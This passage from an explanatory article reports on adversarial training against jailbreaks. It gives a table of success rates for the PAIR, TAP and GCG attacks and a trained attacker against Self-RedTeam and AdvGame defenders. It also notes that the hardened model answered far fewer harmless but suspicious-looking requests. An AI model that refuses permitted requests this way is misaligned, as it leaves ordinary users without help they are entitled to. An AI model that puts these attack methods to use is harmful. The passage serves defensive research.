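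They compared the two methods on a model with 7 billion parameters. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests for which each attack succeeded. TAP, like PAIR, searches for readable prompts, while GCG uses the defender's weights to find text that is often unreadable.

| Attack | Original model | Self-RedTeam | AdvGame |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 45.0 | 37.2 | 7.2 |
| TAP | 48.8 | 40.3 | 10.0 |
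| GCG | 61.6 | 23.4 | 25.3 |
| AdvGame's attacker, ten attempts | 55.6 | 40.9 | 11.3 |

The last row comes closest to a test with a fresh adversary. AdvGame's attacker succeeded on 41% of requests against the Self-RedTeam defender, although neither had trained against the other. It succeeded on 11% against AdvGame's own defender, but that is a weaker test because those two had trained together.

A learning attacker helped less than one might expect. When Paulus and colleagues replaced it with one trained only to write prompts in the right format, attack success rose from 8.5% to 16.6% on one set of existing attacks but only from 4.7% to 5.1% on another. They also note that an ideal defender's reply to a given prompt doesn't depend on the attacker's policy. The attacker therefore helps mainly by choosing which prompts the defender practises on.

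As on the narrow road, greater safety left ordinary users worse off. On a second model, AdvGame reduced the success rate of the same existing attacks from 58.6% to 6.4%, but the model then answered only 69.9% of harmless requests that looked suspicious, down from 98.8%.
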